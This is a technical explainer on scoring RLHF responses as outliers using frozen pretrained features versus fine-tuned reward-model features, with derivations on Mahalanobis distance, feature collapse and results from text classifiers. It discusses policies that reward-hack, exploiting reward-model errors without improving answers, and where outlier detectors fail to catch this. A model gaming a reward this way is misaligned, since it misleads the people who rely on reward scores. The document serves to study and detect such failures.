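# Frozen Pretrained Features or Fine-Tuned Reward-Model Features for Outlier Scoring

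## Reward models, their features and what an outlier score measures

A reward model is a language model that gives a response a numerical score. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of turning a pretrained language model into an assistant. RLHF starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the pretrained model learns to imitate example answers. People then judge which of two answers is better, and developers train the reward model on these judgements. Finally, a training algorithm adjusts the assistant, called the policy, so that its responses earn higher scores. The reward model replaces human judges in this last stage because paying people to rate every response would cost too much.

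Some reward-model scores are wrong. One warning sign that takes little compute is an outlier score, a number that grows with a response's distance from a collection of familiar texts. Measuring that distance requires turning the texts into vectors, which several models in or near the RLHF pipeline can do. The distances can differ a good deal depending on which model produces the vectors.

### From text to reward

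A language model passes a prompt and response through a stack of layers and ends with a vector, often a few thousand numbers long. In ordinary use a final matrix converts this vector into a probability for every possible next word. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) gives the usual recipe for a reward model: take an instruction-tuned model and replace that matrix with a single column of weights. Write $\phi(x,y)$ for the vector that the model computes from prompt $x$ and response $y$ (its features) and $w$ for the column of weights (the reward head). The reward is then a weighted sum of the features:

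$$r(x,y) = w \cdot \phi(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

Each training example consists of a prompt, the response that a person chose, $y^+$, and the response that the person rejected, $y^-$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, links rewards to choices:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If one response's reward is 1 higher than the other's, the model predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers it; if it is 3 higher, the chance is about 95%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred, averaged over all pairs. A pair adds about 0.05 to the loss if the chosen response leads by 3, and about 3.05 if it trails by 3.

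This loss depends only on differences between rewards. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, points out that adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. A reward of 4 therefore means little on its own. Training usually changes the weights of the whole network along with $w$, so the features shift towards whatever helps to tell chosen from rejected responses. They may lose differences between texts that don't help predict the preference labels (feature collapse).

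### How the policy leaves familiar ground

The preference pairs usually come from the SFT model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes what usually happens as the policy changes during training. Its responses become less like the reward model's training data, and the reward keeps rising while the quality that a human would see stalls or falls. Researchers call this overoptimization. They also use the term reward hacking, which means that the policy gains reward by exploiting reward errors without improving its responses.

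More preference data on SFT responses will not necessarily make a reward model accurate on the current policy's responses. Suppose that no setting of the reward model's weights reproduces human judgement exactly. The weights that fit SFT responses best will then generally differ from those that fit the current policy's responses best, and training on unlimited pairs from the SFT model converges on the former. Ackermann and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which each response is a point in a square and the reward model has only four hidden units. The reward model ranked points well near the starting policy but badly once the policy had moved, and the true reward rose and then fell. They made the model tiny on purpose, so the toy problem shows the mechanism but gives little evidence of how large the effect is in a reward model with billions of weights.

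*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that a good fit to the preference data guarantees little about the outputs that optimization will find. The drift of those outputs away from the training data can be visible in the reward model's features. In *CoRe* (2026), a paper on video generation, real and generated videos formed almost separate groups in the features that feed the reward head, and only 1.3% of a sample's nearest neighbours came from the other group. The generated videos lay beyond the high-reward end of the real ones, in a region where the reward model had no training examples, and received uniformly high rewards. This evidence comes from a single run with a fixed reward model, on video, and the gap between real and generated footage may well be wider than the gap between a language model's answers before and after training.

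Developers already restrain the policy by subtracting from the reward a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's word probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, argue that this restricts harmless changes in wording as well as harmful ones. An outlier penalty is based on the response's position in feature space instead of on word probabilities.

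### Three encoders that could supply the features

The frozen base model is the pretrained language model before any training on the task. Its features reflect broad training on many kinds of text and have not been changed by preference labels. Using it requires an extra pass through a second large network for every response, unless the reward model already runs on frozen features. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) computes the features of a frozen language model once, in advance, and trains only a reward head on top.

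A sentence encoder is a separate, usually much smaller model trained to give texts of similar meaning similar vectors. It takes little compute to run. Because it is not trained on the preference data, there is no reason to expect its similarities to reflect the properties that make a reward go wrong.

A preference-trained reward model already produces $\phi$ when it computes the reward, so obtaining these last-layer features takes no extra computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) builds its uncertainty estimate entirely from them. The reward head also computes the reward from $\phi$, so anything that affects the reward must also change $\phi$. However, these features may suffer from feature collapse.

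A frozen encoder may already have been fine-tuned. Some methods in *RewardUQ* keep the encoder fixed and train only small heads. That encoder is sometimes a generic Qwen 3 model and sometimes a Skywork model that its developers had already tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. The Skywork features count as fine-tuned, even though the encoder is not trained further.

### Computing an outlier score

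The procedure is the same whichever encoder supplies the vectors, and it begins with a reference set of familiar texts. Miao and colleagues use responses from the SFT model, so their distance measures how far the assistant's responses have moved from that model's. Zhang and colleagues use the chosen and rejected responses in the preference data, so their distance measures how far a response is from the reward model's training data. If the preference pairs came from the SFT model, the two reference sets are nearly the same.

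Next, compute features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$ for the $n$ reference texts, their mean $\mu$, and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the features vary in each direction:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\phi_i-\mu)(\phi_i-\mu)^\top.$$

The Mahalanobis distance of a new response with features $\phi$ is

$$D_M(\phi) = \sqrt{(\phi-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi-\mu)}.$$

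The inverse matrix gives more weight to shifts along directions in which the features vary little. Suppose two features vary independently, one with variance 4 and the other with variance 0.25. A response 2 units from the mean along the first feature has a squared Mahalanobis distance of $2^2/4 = 1$, while a response 2 units away along the second has $2^2/0.25 = 16$. Their straight-line distances are equal, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 4. If the features followed a normal distribution, about 61% of familiar texts would lie at least as far out as the first response, and about 0.03% at least as far out as the second. Miao and colleagues use this kind of calculation to flag responses, with a cut-off of 1%. Real features are at best roughly normal, so it is safer to use these percentages to rank responses than to interpret them as probabilities.

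The outlier score depends most on directions in which the features vary little, and preference training changes which directions those are. The same response can therefore get a low score with one encoder's features and a high score with another's.

There is also a practical catch. With fewer reference texts than features, $\Sigma$ has no inverse. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by adding a small multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix $I$. Their score is a close relative of the Mahalanobis distance,

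$$U(\phi) = b\sqrt{\phi^\top M^{-1}\phi}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i \phi_i\phi_i^\top,$$

where $b$ is a scaling constant and the sum runs over all responses in the preference data. It measures from the origin instead of the mean, and it is large in directions that the preference data barely covers. They prove that, for an infinitely wide network and with high probability, the gap between the learned reward and the true one is at most $U$ plus a constant. This is a ceiling on the error. A response can have a large $U$ and a perfectly good reward.

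Nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of the reference set. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, use the following version. Scale every feature vector to length 1, giving $z = \phi/\lVert\phi\rVert$, find the $k$-th closest reference vector $z_{(k)}$, and take

$$D_{k\mathrm{NN}}(\phi) = \lVert z - z_{(k)}\rVert_2.$$

Because of the scaling, only the vector's direction matters. The nearest-neighbour method suits a reference set that falls into separate clusters, such as recipes and legal advice. The overall mean then lies in the empty space between the clusters, so a text in that gap gets a small Mahalanobis distance but a large nearest-neighbour distance. For classifiers, Uppaal and colleagues compute one mean per class and take the smallest Mahalanobis distance. Preference data has no classes, so reward-model studies generally use a single mean.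 The nearest-neighbour method requires storing the reference vectors and searching them for every new response.

The last step subtracts a multiple of the distance from the reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \gamma\,D(x,y), \qquad \gamma > 0.$$

Suppose one response has reward 3 and distance 4, and another has reward 2 and distance 1. Subtracting $\gamma$ times the distance, with $\gamma = 0.5$, gives adjusted rewards of 1 and 1.5, so the second response now ranks higher. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) uses the term pessimism for the general idea of assigning a lower reward where the reward is uncertain. A common alternative is to train several reward models and subtract a multiple of the variance of their scores, which requires keeping all the models in memory.

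The right $\gamma$ depends on the encoder. The squared Mahalanobis distance averages exactly the number of features over the reference set, so with 4,096 features, a response like those in the reference set typically has a distance of about 64. A $\gamma$ tuned for a small sentence encoder will not work for a large reward model.

### Reading AUROC and FPR95

AUROC, one of the two numbers that studies of outlier scores mostly report, is the chance that a randomly drawn outlier gets a higher score than a randomly drawn familiar text. If four familiar texts score 1, 2, 3 and 4 and two outliers score 3.5 and 5, the outlier scores higher in 7 of the 8 possible pairings. The AUROC is therefore 0.875, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

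FPR95 is the share of outliers that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar texts. Lower is better.

Two detectors can have similar AUROCs but very different FPR95 values. Uppaal and colleagues tested two fine-tuned versions of the language model RoBERTa, with newsgroup posts as the familiar text, film-review sentences as the outliers, and nearest-neighbour distance as the score. The AUROCs were 0.935 and 0.973, but the FPR95 values were 71.3% and 15.5%. For anyone who planned to act on the flags, the first detector would be nearly useless and the second decent.

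Neither number accounts for how rare outliers are in practice. If 100 of 10,000 responses are outliers, a detector with an FPR95 of 25% catches 75 of them but also flags 495 familiar responses, so only about one flag in eight is correct. Both numbers also depend on the pair of datasets used to compute them. A score may easily separate newsgroup posts from film reviews (a domain shift, meaning a change in source, style or length) but do much worse on new topics within one newspaper (a same-domain shift).

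### Unfamiliar text and wrong rewards

AUROC and FPR95 measure how well an outlier score separates any two groups, so they can also test whether it ranks responses the reward model scored wrongly above those it scored correctly. A developer who subtracts $\gamma D$ from the reward needs a score that does this. Most research on outlier scores measures how well they detect unfamiliar text, and a score can do that well while giving almost no information about which rewards are wrong.

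In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) took a reward model that scores English summaries and tested it on summaries translated into French, Spanish and German. The model picked the summary that people preferred in 72.3% of the English pairs and 65.7% of the translated pairs, so its accuracy was 6.6 percentage points lower on the unfamiliar text.

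Now imagine a perfect detector of translated text, with an AUROC of 1.0 on that task, and an equal mix of English and translated pairs. Out of 100 of each, the reward model misranks about 28 English and 34 translated pairs. The detector flags all 100 translated pairs, so it catches 34 of the 62 errors and raises a false alarm on 66 pairs that the reward model ranked correctly. As a detector of wrong rewards its AUROC is about 0.54, barely above guessing. (The real detector in the study, which uses only the two rewards and no distance, reached 0.73 at spotting the translations.)

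This calculation uses a single small reward model and one artificial shift, and some of the 28 English "errors" will be noise in the human labels. A shift that damaged the rewards more would narrow the gap between the two tests. But a score that only separates familiar from unfamiliar text cannot detect errors on familiar text. To do better, the features would have to place misjudged responses farther out than well-judged ones within each group. Whether preference training helps or hurts with that is a separate question from whether it helps detect French.

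## Theory: what fine-tuning can erase and what each feature space can show

Preference training changes the vector that a reward model computes for each text. It may rotate the vectors, stretch them along some directions and squeeze them along others. These changes don't affect Mahalanobis distance, so for that score they are no reason to prefer a frozen encoder. Fine-tuning does harm when it removes or nearly removes a direction, or when it moves texts that used to differ onto the same point.

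### Which changes alter the distance

Suppose training turns every feature vector $\phi$ into $A\phi + b$, where $b$ is a fixed shift and $A$ is an invertible matrix, meaning that some other matrix undoes its effect. The mean becomes $A\mu + b$ and the covariance matrix becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$. The new squared distance is

$$\begin{aligned} D'^2 &= (\phi-\mu)^\top A^\top (A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1} A(\phi-\mu)\\ &= (\phi-\mu)^\top A^\top (A^\top)^{-1}\Sigma^{-1}A^{-1}A(\phi-\mu) = D_M^2. \end{aligned}$$

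*Novelty Detection on Radio Astronomy Data using Signatures* (2024) gives this property as a reason to use Mahalanobis distance for detecting novelty. For example, the earlier response was 2 units out along a feature with variance 0.25, so its squared distance was 16. Multiplying the feature by 10 puts the response 20 units out and raises the variance to 25, so the squared distance is still $400/25 = 16$.

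Nearest-neighbour distance, by contrast, is unchanged by rotation but can change when individual features are stretched or shrunk. For example, a reference vector $(1, 0)$ and a response $(1, 1)$ are 0.77 apart after scaling to length 1. Shrinking the second feature by a factor of 20 turns the response into $(1, 0.05)$, which is only 0.05 from the reference vector after the same scaling.

Mahalanobis distance also loses its protection against shrinking features once a developer adds a ridge, the small multiple of the identity matrix that makes $\Sigma$ invertible. Suppose a model represents a response by two independent features, quality $q$ and style $s$, each with mean 0 and variance 1 over the reference set. With a ridge of 0.01, a response 6 units from the mean in $s$ gets a style contribution of $36/1.01 \approx 35.6$ to its squared distance. If fine-tuning shrinks $s$ by a factor of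 20 for every text, the response is 0.3 units from the mean, the variance of $s$ is 0.0025, and the contribution falls to $0.09/(0.0025+0.01) = 7.2$. The contribution is 0 if fine-tuning erases $s$.

| Effect of fine-tuning on $s$ | Contribution without a ridge | Contribution with a ridge of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 35.6 |
| Shrinks it 10 times | 36 | 18.0 |
| Shrinks it 20 times | 36 | 7.2 |
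| Shrinks it 100 times | 36 | 0.36 |
| Erases it | Undefined ($\Sigma$ has no inverse) | 0 |

A smaller ridge recovers some of the lost signal until rounding error or too few reference texts make the tiny variances unreliable, but nothing can recover a direction that fine-tuning has erased.

The example assumes that fine-tuning shrinks $s$ as much for unfamiliar responses as for familiar ones. It might not. If the familiar texts shrank 20 times in $s$ but the odd response stayed 6 units out, its contribution would be $36/0.0125 = 2{,}880$. *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) attributes the strength of Mahalanobis distance to this effect: an input that breaks a pattern common to the whole training set scores very high. Partial feature collapse can therefore sharpen an outlier score as well as blunt it, depending on what the network does with texts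 unlike its training data. (The same paper, on images, found that general pretrained features worked well even for medical scans, which is mild support for frozen encoders.)

The number of features also matters. With two features, an extra 35.6 in squared distance is easy to detect. With 4,096 independent, normally distributed features and no ridge, the squared distance of a familiar text averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 90. Lying 6 units out in $s$ then raises an otherwise ordinary response's squared distance by only 0.4 standard deviations, and the AUROC for such responses is about 0.61. If preference training left ten directions, including $s$, the average would be 10, the standard deviation would be about 4.5, and the same response would stand out. Losing irrelevant directions helps whenever the outlier differs along a direction that training keeps.

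Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, measured how much irrelevant directions hurt outlier detection in four image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They kept only the 32 to 256 directions in which familiar and unfamiliar images together varied most, choosing the number that gave the best AUROC. This improved the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions that suited one collection of outliers made detection worse on others. They also needed the unfamiliar images to make the choice, so a developer who doesn't know what the policy will produce can't choose directions this way.

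### Collapse in models with one target

The main theoretical reason to expect fine-tuning to erase information is neural collapse, a pattern observed in classifiers. When a classifier keeps training after it has stopped making errors on its training data, the last-layer features of each class often bunch around the class mean, the class means become equally distant from one another, and the final layer's weights align with them. Two texts of the same class then have almost the same features, even if they read very differently.

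Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, found a counterpart to neural collapse in networks that predict numbers. Their six datasets covered simulated robots, a driving simulator and estimating age from photographs. When a network predicted $n$ numbers, its last-layer features fell close to the $n$-dimensional subspace spanned by the final layer's weights. With a single target, such as age, this subspace is a line.

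To explain this, they study an idealised network whose feature vectors $h_i$ are free to take any value. For a single target, training then minimises

$$\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(w\cdot h_i + b - y_i)^2 + \frac{\lambda_H}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert h_i\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_W}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the target for example $i$ and the two $\lambda$ terms penalise large features and weights. Split each $h_i$ into a part along $w$ and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part makes no difference to the prediction $w \cdot h_i + b$, but it adds to the penalty, so at the minimum it is zero. All the features then lie along $w$, each at a distance from the origin proportional to $|y_i - \bar y|$, where $\bar y$ is the average target. They record the target and nothing else about the input.

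If both $\lambda$ terms are zero, the perpendicular part adds nothing to the loss and can be anything, so there is no collapse. The experiments were consistent with this. Networks did not collapse when trained without weight decay, a standard technique that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, but a small amount of it was enough to produce collapse.

Taking features from an earlier layer may not avoid the problem. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found the same structure below the last layer in fully connected and convolutional networks. They define a collapsed layer as one that contains only information about the target. Collapse was more likely near the output, so a layer far enough down should keep more information. The number of dimensions in the collapsed features also followed the real complexity of the target. When a network predicted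 four closely related running times of the same program, these features varied in about one dimension instead of four. Weight decay was again necessary. On driving images, a network with a weight decay of 0.005 collapsed, while networks with 0.0005 or less did not, although their errors were also low.

### From regression to preference pairs

These experiments and theorems on regression collapse all use squared error with a known target for every input, but reward models have no such targets. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes their training as logistic regression on reward differences, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reduces it to binary classification of pairs.

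Part of the argument carries over. With the usual small linear head, the Bradley-Terry loss depends on the features only through $w \cdot \phi$, so in the idealised model any penalty on the size of the features again removes everything perpendicular to $w$. The result is even more extreme than in regression. If each response appears in only one pair, the minimum puts every chosen response at one point and every rejected response at the opposite point, so a chosen recipe and a chosen piece of legal advice would have identical features.

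It is conjecture that real reward models come near this state, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Collapse typically appears after a network has fitted its training data almost perfectly, but preference labels are noisy, and developers usually stop training after a few passes, long before the model has memorised them. Many language models also rescale their final vector to a roughly fixed length, so their features can't lie along a line through the origin at a distance that grows with the reward, although they could still fall on a curve.

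Weight decay is also weak at typical fine-tuning settings. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.01, each step multiplies a weight by about $1 - 10^{-7}$. Shrinking a direction by a factor of 20 through weight decay alone would take 30 million steps in one layer, or a million if 30 layers shrank it together. One pass over 100,000 preference pairs in batches of 32 takes about 3,000 steps.

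The starting point matters as well. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that much of the behaviour of deep networks already shows up in simple networks without non-linear steps. In the simplest one, a feature $x$ with variance 1 reaches the output through two weights, $a$ in the body of the network and $b$ in the head, and the correct value of the product $ab$ is $S$. Under gradient descent on squared error,

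$$\frac{da}{dt} = -b\,(ab - S), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = -a\,(ab - S),$$

so each weight's rate of change is proportional to the other weight, and $a^2 - b^2$ stays constant. If both weights start tiny, features that help to predict the target grow and the others stay tiny. Nam and colleagues use this to explain why networks trained from scratch collapse.

A pretrained network starts from different weights. Suppose its body already passes on style at full strength, $a = 1$, the head has a small random weight on it, $b = 0.1$, and style has nothing to do with the target, so $S = 0$. Training drives $ab$ to zero while $a^2 - b^2$ stays at 0.99, so $b$ goes to 0 and $a$ ends at 0.995. The head then gives style no weight, but the body still passes on almost all of it. A real reward model is not linear and its optimiser is not plain gradient descent, so the amount lost in practice has to be measured.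 Still, this calculation suggests that fine-tuning erases much less than training from scratch does, and that anything lost in a reward model is lost for reasons other than weight decay.

Frozen features are under less pressure to collapse onto a single line, because a language model in pretraining predicts the next word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, usually more than the number of features.

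### What each encoder can detect

If two responses to the same prompt have identical features in the reward model, $\phi(x,y_1) = \phi(x,y_2)$, then $r(x,y_1) = r(x,y_2)$, because the head computes the reward from $\phi$ alone. Any outlier score computed from $\phi$ is also the same for both. If one response is correct and the other contains a serious mistake, at least one of the rewards is wrong, and no function of those features, including Mahalanobis distance, can be used to identify which. A frozen encoder may give the two responses different features, so a score computed from them might place the bad response farther out. This isn't guaranteed, because the encoder has no information about which response people would prefer.

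Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then measured how well a Mahalanobis score on its features detected dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above guessing, because telling cats from airplanes and trucks does not require features that distinguish cats from dogs. To estimate the best that any score could do on harder datasets, they trained a linear classifier directly on the features of familiar and unfamiliar images, but even this could not separate them cleanly. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a non-linear detector might find differences that a linear one misses. These networks also learned from a fixed set of labels without broad pretraining, so the result is probably closer to a worst case for a fine-tuned language model.

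Under full collapse, the reward model's own features add nothing at all. If every $\phi$ lies on one line, the distance from the mean along that line is the difference in reward, up to scale, and so

$$D_M(\phi) = \frac{|r - \bar r|}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward over the reference set. The outlier score is then a restatement of the reward. Subtracting $\gamma D_M$ keeps the order of all above-average responses if $\gamma < \sigma_r$ and reverses it if $\gamma > \sigma_r$. It can't single out one suspicious response among several with the same high reward.

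Without collapse, the equation becomes an inequality, $D_M(\phi) \ge |r - \bar r|/\sigma_r$, because Mahalanobis distance is the largest number of standard deviations by which a response departs from the mean along any direction, and $w$ is one of those directions. If rewards on the reference set average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, a response with a reward of 10 must have a distance of at least 5. That distance would clearly mark an outlier if only a few directions survived, but with 4,096 features it is far below that of a typical familiar text, so the bound is useless in practice. For frozen features, the bound is guaranteed only if the reward is a linear function of them.

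### Uncertainty in the reward head

There is a statistical reason to care about distance in the reward model's own features. Assume that the true reward is exactly $w^* \cdot \phi$ plus noise, for some unknown weights $w^*$. The training data determine the weights well along directions in which the features vary a lot, and badly along directions in which they hardly vary. With features centred on their mean, the uncertainty in the predicted reward is proportional to

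$$u(\phi) = \phi^\top(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\phi,$$

which is the squared Mahalanobis distance with a ridge. If $n$ training examples each carry noise with variance 1, the variance of the prediction is about $u(\phi)/n$.

For the response 6 units out in style, $u \approx 35.6$, so with 10,000 examples the standard deviation of the predicted reward is only $\sqrt{35.6/10{,}000} \approx 0.06$. An error of that size would rarely change which of two responses ranks higher. If the assumption held everywhere, a very unusual response could still get an accurate reward. Distance still matters because the assumption may fail far from the reference set. For example, people may like a little more enthusiasm but dislike a lot of it, and a straight line fitted to the familiar range would not capture that change.

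In preference data, a feature that records the prompt's topic has the same value for both responses in a pair, so it cancels when the loss compares their rewards. Strictly, the matrix in $u$ should be a sum over the differences $\phi(x,y^+) - \phi(x,y^-)$, with more weight on pairs whose rewards are close. A Mahalanobis distance over individual responses will flag a rare topic even when the reward model ranks answers on that topic well.

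The formula assumes that $\phi$ contains everything that affects the true reward. To see what happens when it doesn't, suppose in the example with $q$ and $s$ that the true reward is $q + \beta s$ and the response is again 6 units out in $s$.

- If $\beta = 0$, people don't care about style. Fine-tuned features without $s$ give a contribution of 0, which is right, and the 35.6 from frozen features is a false alarm.
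- If $\beta = 0.5$ and fine-tuning has erased $s$, the reward is wrong by 3, a large error. The fine-tuned contribution is still 0, and only the frozen features give a warning. This can happen when the two responses in each training pair share a style, so that the labels carry no information about it.
- If the head gives $s$ a weight, then $s$ is still present in the features and both encoders can detect the response. The fine-tuned features probably do it better, as they are likely to contain fewer irrelevant directions.

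The third case includes the most direct kind of reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward by moving $\phi$ along $w$. If the policy instead gets worse at something the head gives no weight, such as factual accuracy in a reward model trained mostly on tone, the reward stays the same and the fine-tuned features may too. A frozen encoder has a better chance of detecting that change.

When the reward model is a head on frozen features, the two feature spaces are the same, so preference training can't erase anything from them. But the features have not adapted to the task, so the reward may be less accurate to begin with.

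### Training an encoder to preserve distances

One reply to all this is that feature collapse is a choice, and that training can forbid it. Methods of this kind try to keep the distance between two feature vectors within fixed multiples of the distance between the inputs. Many networks consist of residual layers, which add a correction to their input: $h(x) = x + g(x)$. Suppose that the correction changes slowly, so that $\lVert g(x) - g(x')\rVert \le c\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$ with $c < 1$. Then by the triangle inequality

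$$(1-c)\,\lVert x - x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x) - h(x')\rVert \;\le\; (1+c)\,\lVert x - x'\rVert,$$

and the layer cannot merge two different inputs. Spectral normalisation enforces the condition by dividing each weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, then scaling it to the desired size. The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, a well-known method of this type, adds an output layer whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

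The guarantee weakens with depth because the layers' factors multiply. With $c = 0.1$ and 32 layers, the lower limit is $0.9^{32} \approx 0.034$, which still allows a direction to shrink by a factor of 29, more than in the worked example. A smaller $c$ tightens the limit but leaves the layers less able to learn. The guarantee is also hard to apply to language models, because attention, which mixes information between words, does not satisfy a bound of this form unless its inputs are limited in size. Imposing such a bound on a pretrained model means altering weights that already work.

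It is also hard to choose which distance to preserve. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" differ by one character but could differ greatly in quality. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses a weaker requirement than preserving distance. It calls an encoder $\varepsilon$-separating if two responses with identical features are never more than $\varepsilon$ apart in some measure such as edit distance. This forbids merging very different responses but doesn't limit how much the encoder shrinks distances. If people's judgements change smoothly with edit distance, merging near-identical responses does little harm. In the simplest case, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and judgements that change by at most 1 unit per unit of distance, merging causes a mean squared error of at most 0.0025 in the predicted win rates, or at most about 5 percentage points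 for a typical pair. The dosage example breaks the smoothness assumption, and so do most factual errors.

### The cost of richer features

Keeping more distinctions could also make the reward harder to fit. Dong and colleagues study reward models that learn from many annotators who disagree. Pooled judgements can form a cycle, in which most annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no single score per response can reproduce this pattern.

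They split a reward model's excess loss, its loss above that of a perfect predictor of the pooled judgements, into two parts. The embedding loss comes from merging responses that people treat differently. The agreement cost comes from preferences that no single score can reproduce, given the distinctions the features keep. Richer features lower the embedding loss, but they can expose preference cycles that coarser features hid.

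The smallest example has three responses, A, B and C, each beating the next in the cycle with probability 2/3. If the features merge A and C, the model must predict 1/2 for that pair, but the true probability is 1/3 or 2/3, depending on the order. If the features keep all three apart, the reward differences around the cycle must add up to 0, but matching the preferences would require a sum of $3\log 2 \approx 2.08$.

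The total loss in that example is the same whether the features merge A and C or keep all three responses distinct. In both cases the best rewards are equal, so every prediction is 50% and the excess loss is about 0.057 per pair. Separating A and C only turns embedding loss into agreement cost. More generally, richer features never raise the lowest achievable loss if they contain everything in the poorer ones and the head can be any function, because the head can always copy what it did before.

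In their experiments, on synthetic data and on human ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot dialogues, the total was nonetheless often lowest with an intermediate number of features. By the argument above, that probably reflects how they fitted the reward or the limits they placed on it. It may well also happen in practice, where data are finite and the head is simple. Dong and colleagues also show that training the features and the reward together, as the policy shifts towards high-reward responses, may not find the best balance. In their analysis, the process can settle only when all responses get the same reward.

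All of this concerns how well the reward fits human preferences, and an outlier score does not need to reproduce preference cycles. A developer who accepts compact features for the reward can still compute distances in a richer space, but this requires a second pass through a frozen model.

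## Experiments with text classifiers: frozen and fine-tuned features compared

Whether a second pass through a frozen model is worth the extra compute depends on how much fine-tuning weakens the features for outlier detection. The most direct measurements come from text classifiers. Researchers use a pretrained language model to compute features for some familiar texts and some outliers. They then fine-tune the model to sort the familiar texts into classes, compute the features again, and check which version detects the outliers better.

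Two 2023 studies compared frozen and fine-tuned features from RoBERTa, which has roughly 125 million weights. One was by Uppaal and colleagues, and the other was *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, by Chen, Yang and colleagues. Both found that frozen features were better at detecting a domain shift and that fine-tuned features were better at detecting new classes within the same kind of text.

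### Why researchers first used fine-tuned features

Earlier work mostly scored outliers with fine-tuned features and got good results. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) studied dialogue assistants, which sort each request into one of the intents they support, such as checking the weather, and should turn down requests that fit none. On CLINC150, a collection of short requests with 150 intents, Mahalanobis distance on fine-tuned RoBERTa features reached an AUROC of 0.984. The same model's confidence in its chosen intent reached 0.971, and a classifier based on word counts reached 0.915.

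They attributed the result to the shape of the fine-tuned feature space. The 150 class means were almost perpendicular to one another and almost equally long, and each text lay close to the mean of its class. This partial feature collapse helped detection because familiar texts varied mainly in about 150 directions, so a text that varied in any other direction got a high Mahalanobis distance. Heat maps of each direction's contribution to the distance showed a clear difference between familiar requests and outliers for fine-tuned RoBERTa, but not for frozen RoBERTa.

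Most of the outliers that Podolskiy and colleagues call "out-of-domain" are unsupported requests to the same assistant, so this is a same-domain shift. They also warned that the feature geometry useful for outlier scoring could disappear if the classifier overfits. In a side result, a single mean worked about as well as one mean per class, which supports the use of a single mean in reward-model studies.

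### Frozen features under domain shift

Uppaal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa with three different losses.

- Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, raises the predicted probability of the correct class.
- Task-adaptive pretraining first has the model predict hidden words in the familiar texts for three epochs (passes through the data), then applies cross-entropy.
- The supervised contrastive loss, which they added to cross-entropy, pulls texts of the same class together and pushes other texts away.

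Classification training lasted ten epochs in each case. The frozen features came from the same layer of the pretrained RoBERTa, without fine-tuning.

Most of the tests used 20NewsGroups, a set of internet discussion posts on 20 topics, as the familiar texts. When the outliers were sentences from RTE, a collection drawn from news and Wikipedia, Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 24.8% on the best fine-tuned features (the contrastive ones) and 0% on frozen features. With frozen features, FPR95 was also 0% for five of the six other outlier collections tested against the newsgroup posts, and 1.2% for the sixth, IMDB film reviews. In a separate test with IMDB reviews as the familiar texts and SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, as the outliers, FPR95 was 0.4% with frozen features and 61.8% with the best fine-tuned ones.

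These results are less varied than they look, because seven of the eight domain-shift pairs use newsgroup posts as the familiar text. Chen and colleagues report that these posts average 289 tokens (words or parts of words), against 48 for RTE, so a detector could do well by measuring length alone. The IMDB pair partly controls for this, because film reviews average 230 tokens and Uppaal and colleagues cut every text off at 256. The FPR95 of 1.2% on that pair suggests that frozen features capture more than length, but the test is still easy because film reviews and newsgroup posts also differ in topic and layout.

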